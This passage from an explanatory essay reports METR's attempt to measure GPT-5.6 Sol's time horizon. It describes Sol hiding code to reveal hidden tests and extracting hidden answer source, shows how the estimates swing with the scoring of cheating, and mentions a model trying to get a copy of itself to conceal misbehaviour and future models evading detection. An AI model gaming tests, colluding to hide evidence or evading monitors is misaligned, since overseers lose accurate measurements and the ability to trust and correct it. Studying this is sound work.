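So far, gaming has persisted in new models, enough to disrupt measurements of their abilities. In June, METR (2026) tried to measure the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes skilled people. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the test consists of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and a day. METR detected more cheating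 by Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. In one task, Sol hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed information about the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended on how METR scored such attempts.

| Treatment of cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95 per cent confidence interval |
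|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure, METR's standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | More than 270 hours | None given, as the figure exceeds what the tasks can reliably measure |

Transformer notes that 11.3 hours is roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6, while 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks. Counting cheating as failure assumes that Sol couldn't have done the task honestly, and counting it as success treats the exploit as equivalent to the work. Excluding it assumes that the remaining tasks are representative, but this left METR with no data for several of its most informative long tasks, which implies that every attempt at those tasks involved cheating.

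METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It believed Sol was not far beyond the best existing models, based on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and the long-term trend. It also thinks the wording of tasks and prompts can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve METR's post, though METR reports that the review did not change its conclusions.

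More recent agents also game their specifications, though the average rates of GPT-6 Sol and Claude Opus 5.5 on *CheatBench* differed more than sixfold. Someone who predicted in 2025 that gaming would persist would have been right, but their estimate of the next model's rate could have been off by a factor of six or more.

A low rate of misbehaviour is also ambiguous. METR found it reassuring that Sol misbehaved fairly openly, because this suggested that OpenAI's monitoring would catch more serious problems. It partly credited this openness to OpenAI's practice of not training models against what their written reasoning reveals, which reduces the pressure on a model to hide its intentions. But OpenAI had also reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. If future models show far fewer problems, METR may become more worried,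 because the models may have learned to avoid detection. METR says that ordinary testing before release cannot rule this out without deep access to a developer's internal systems.
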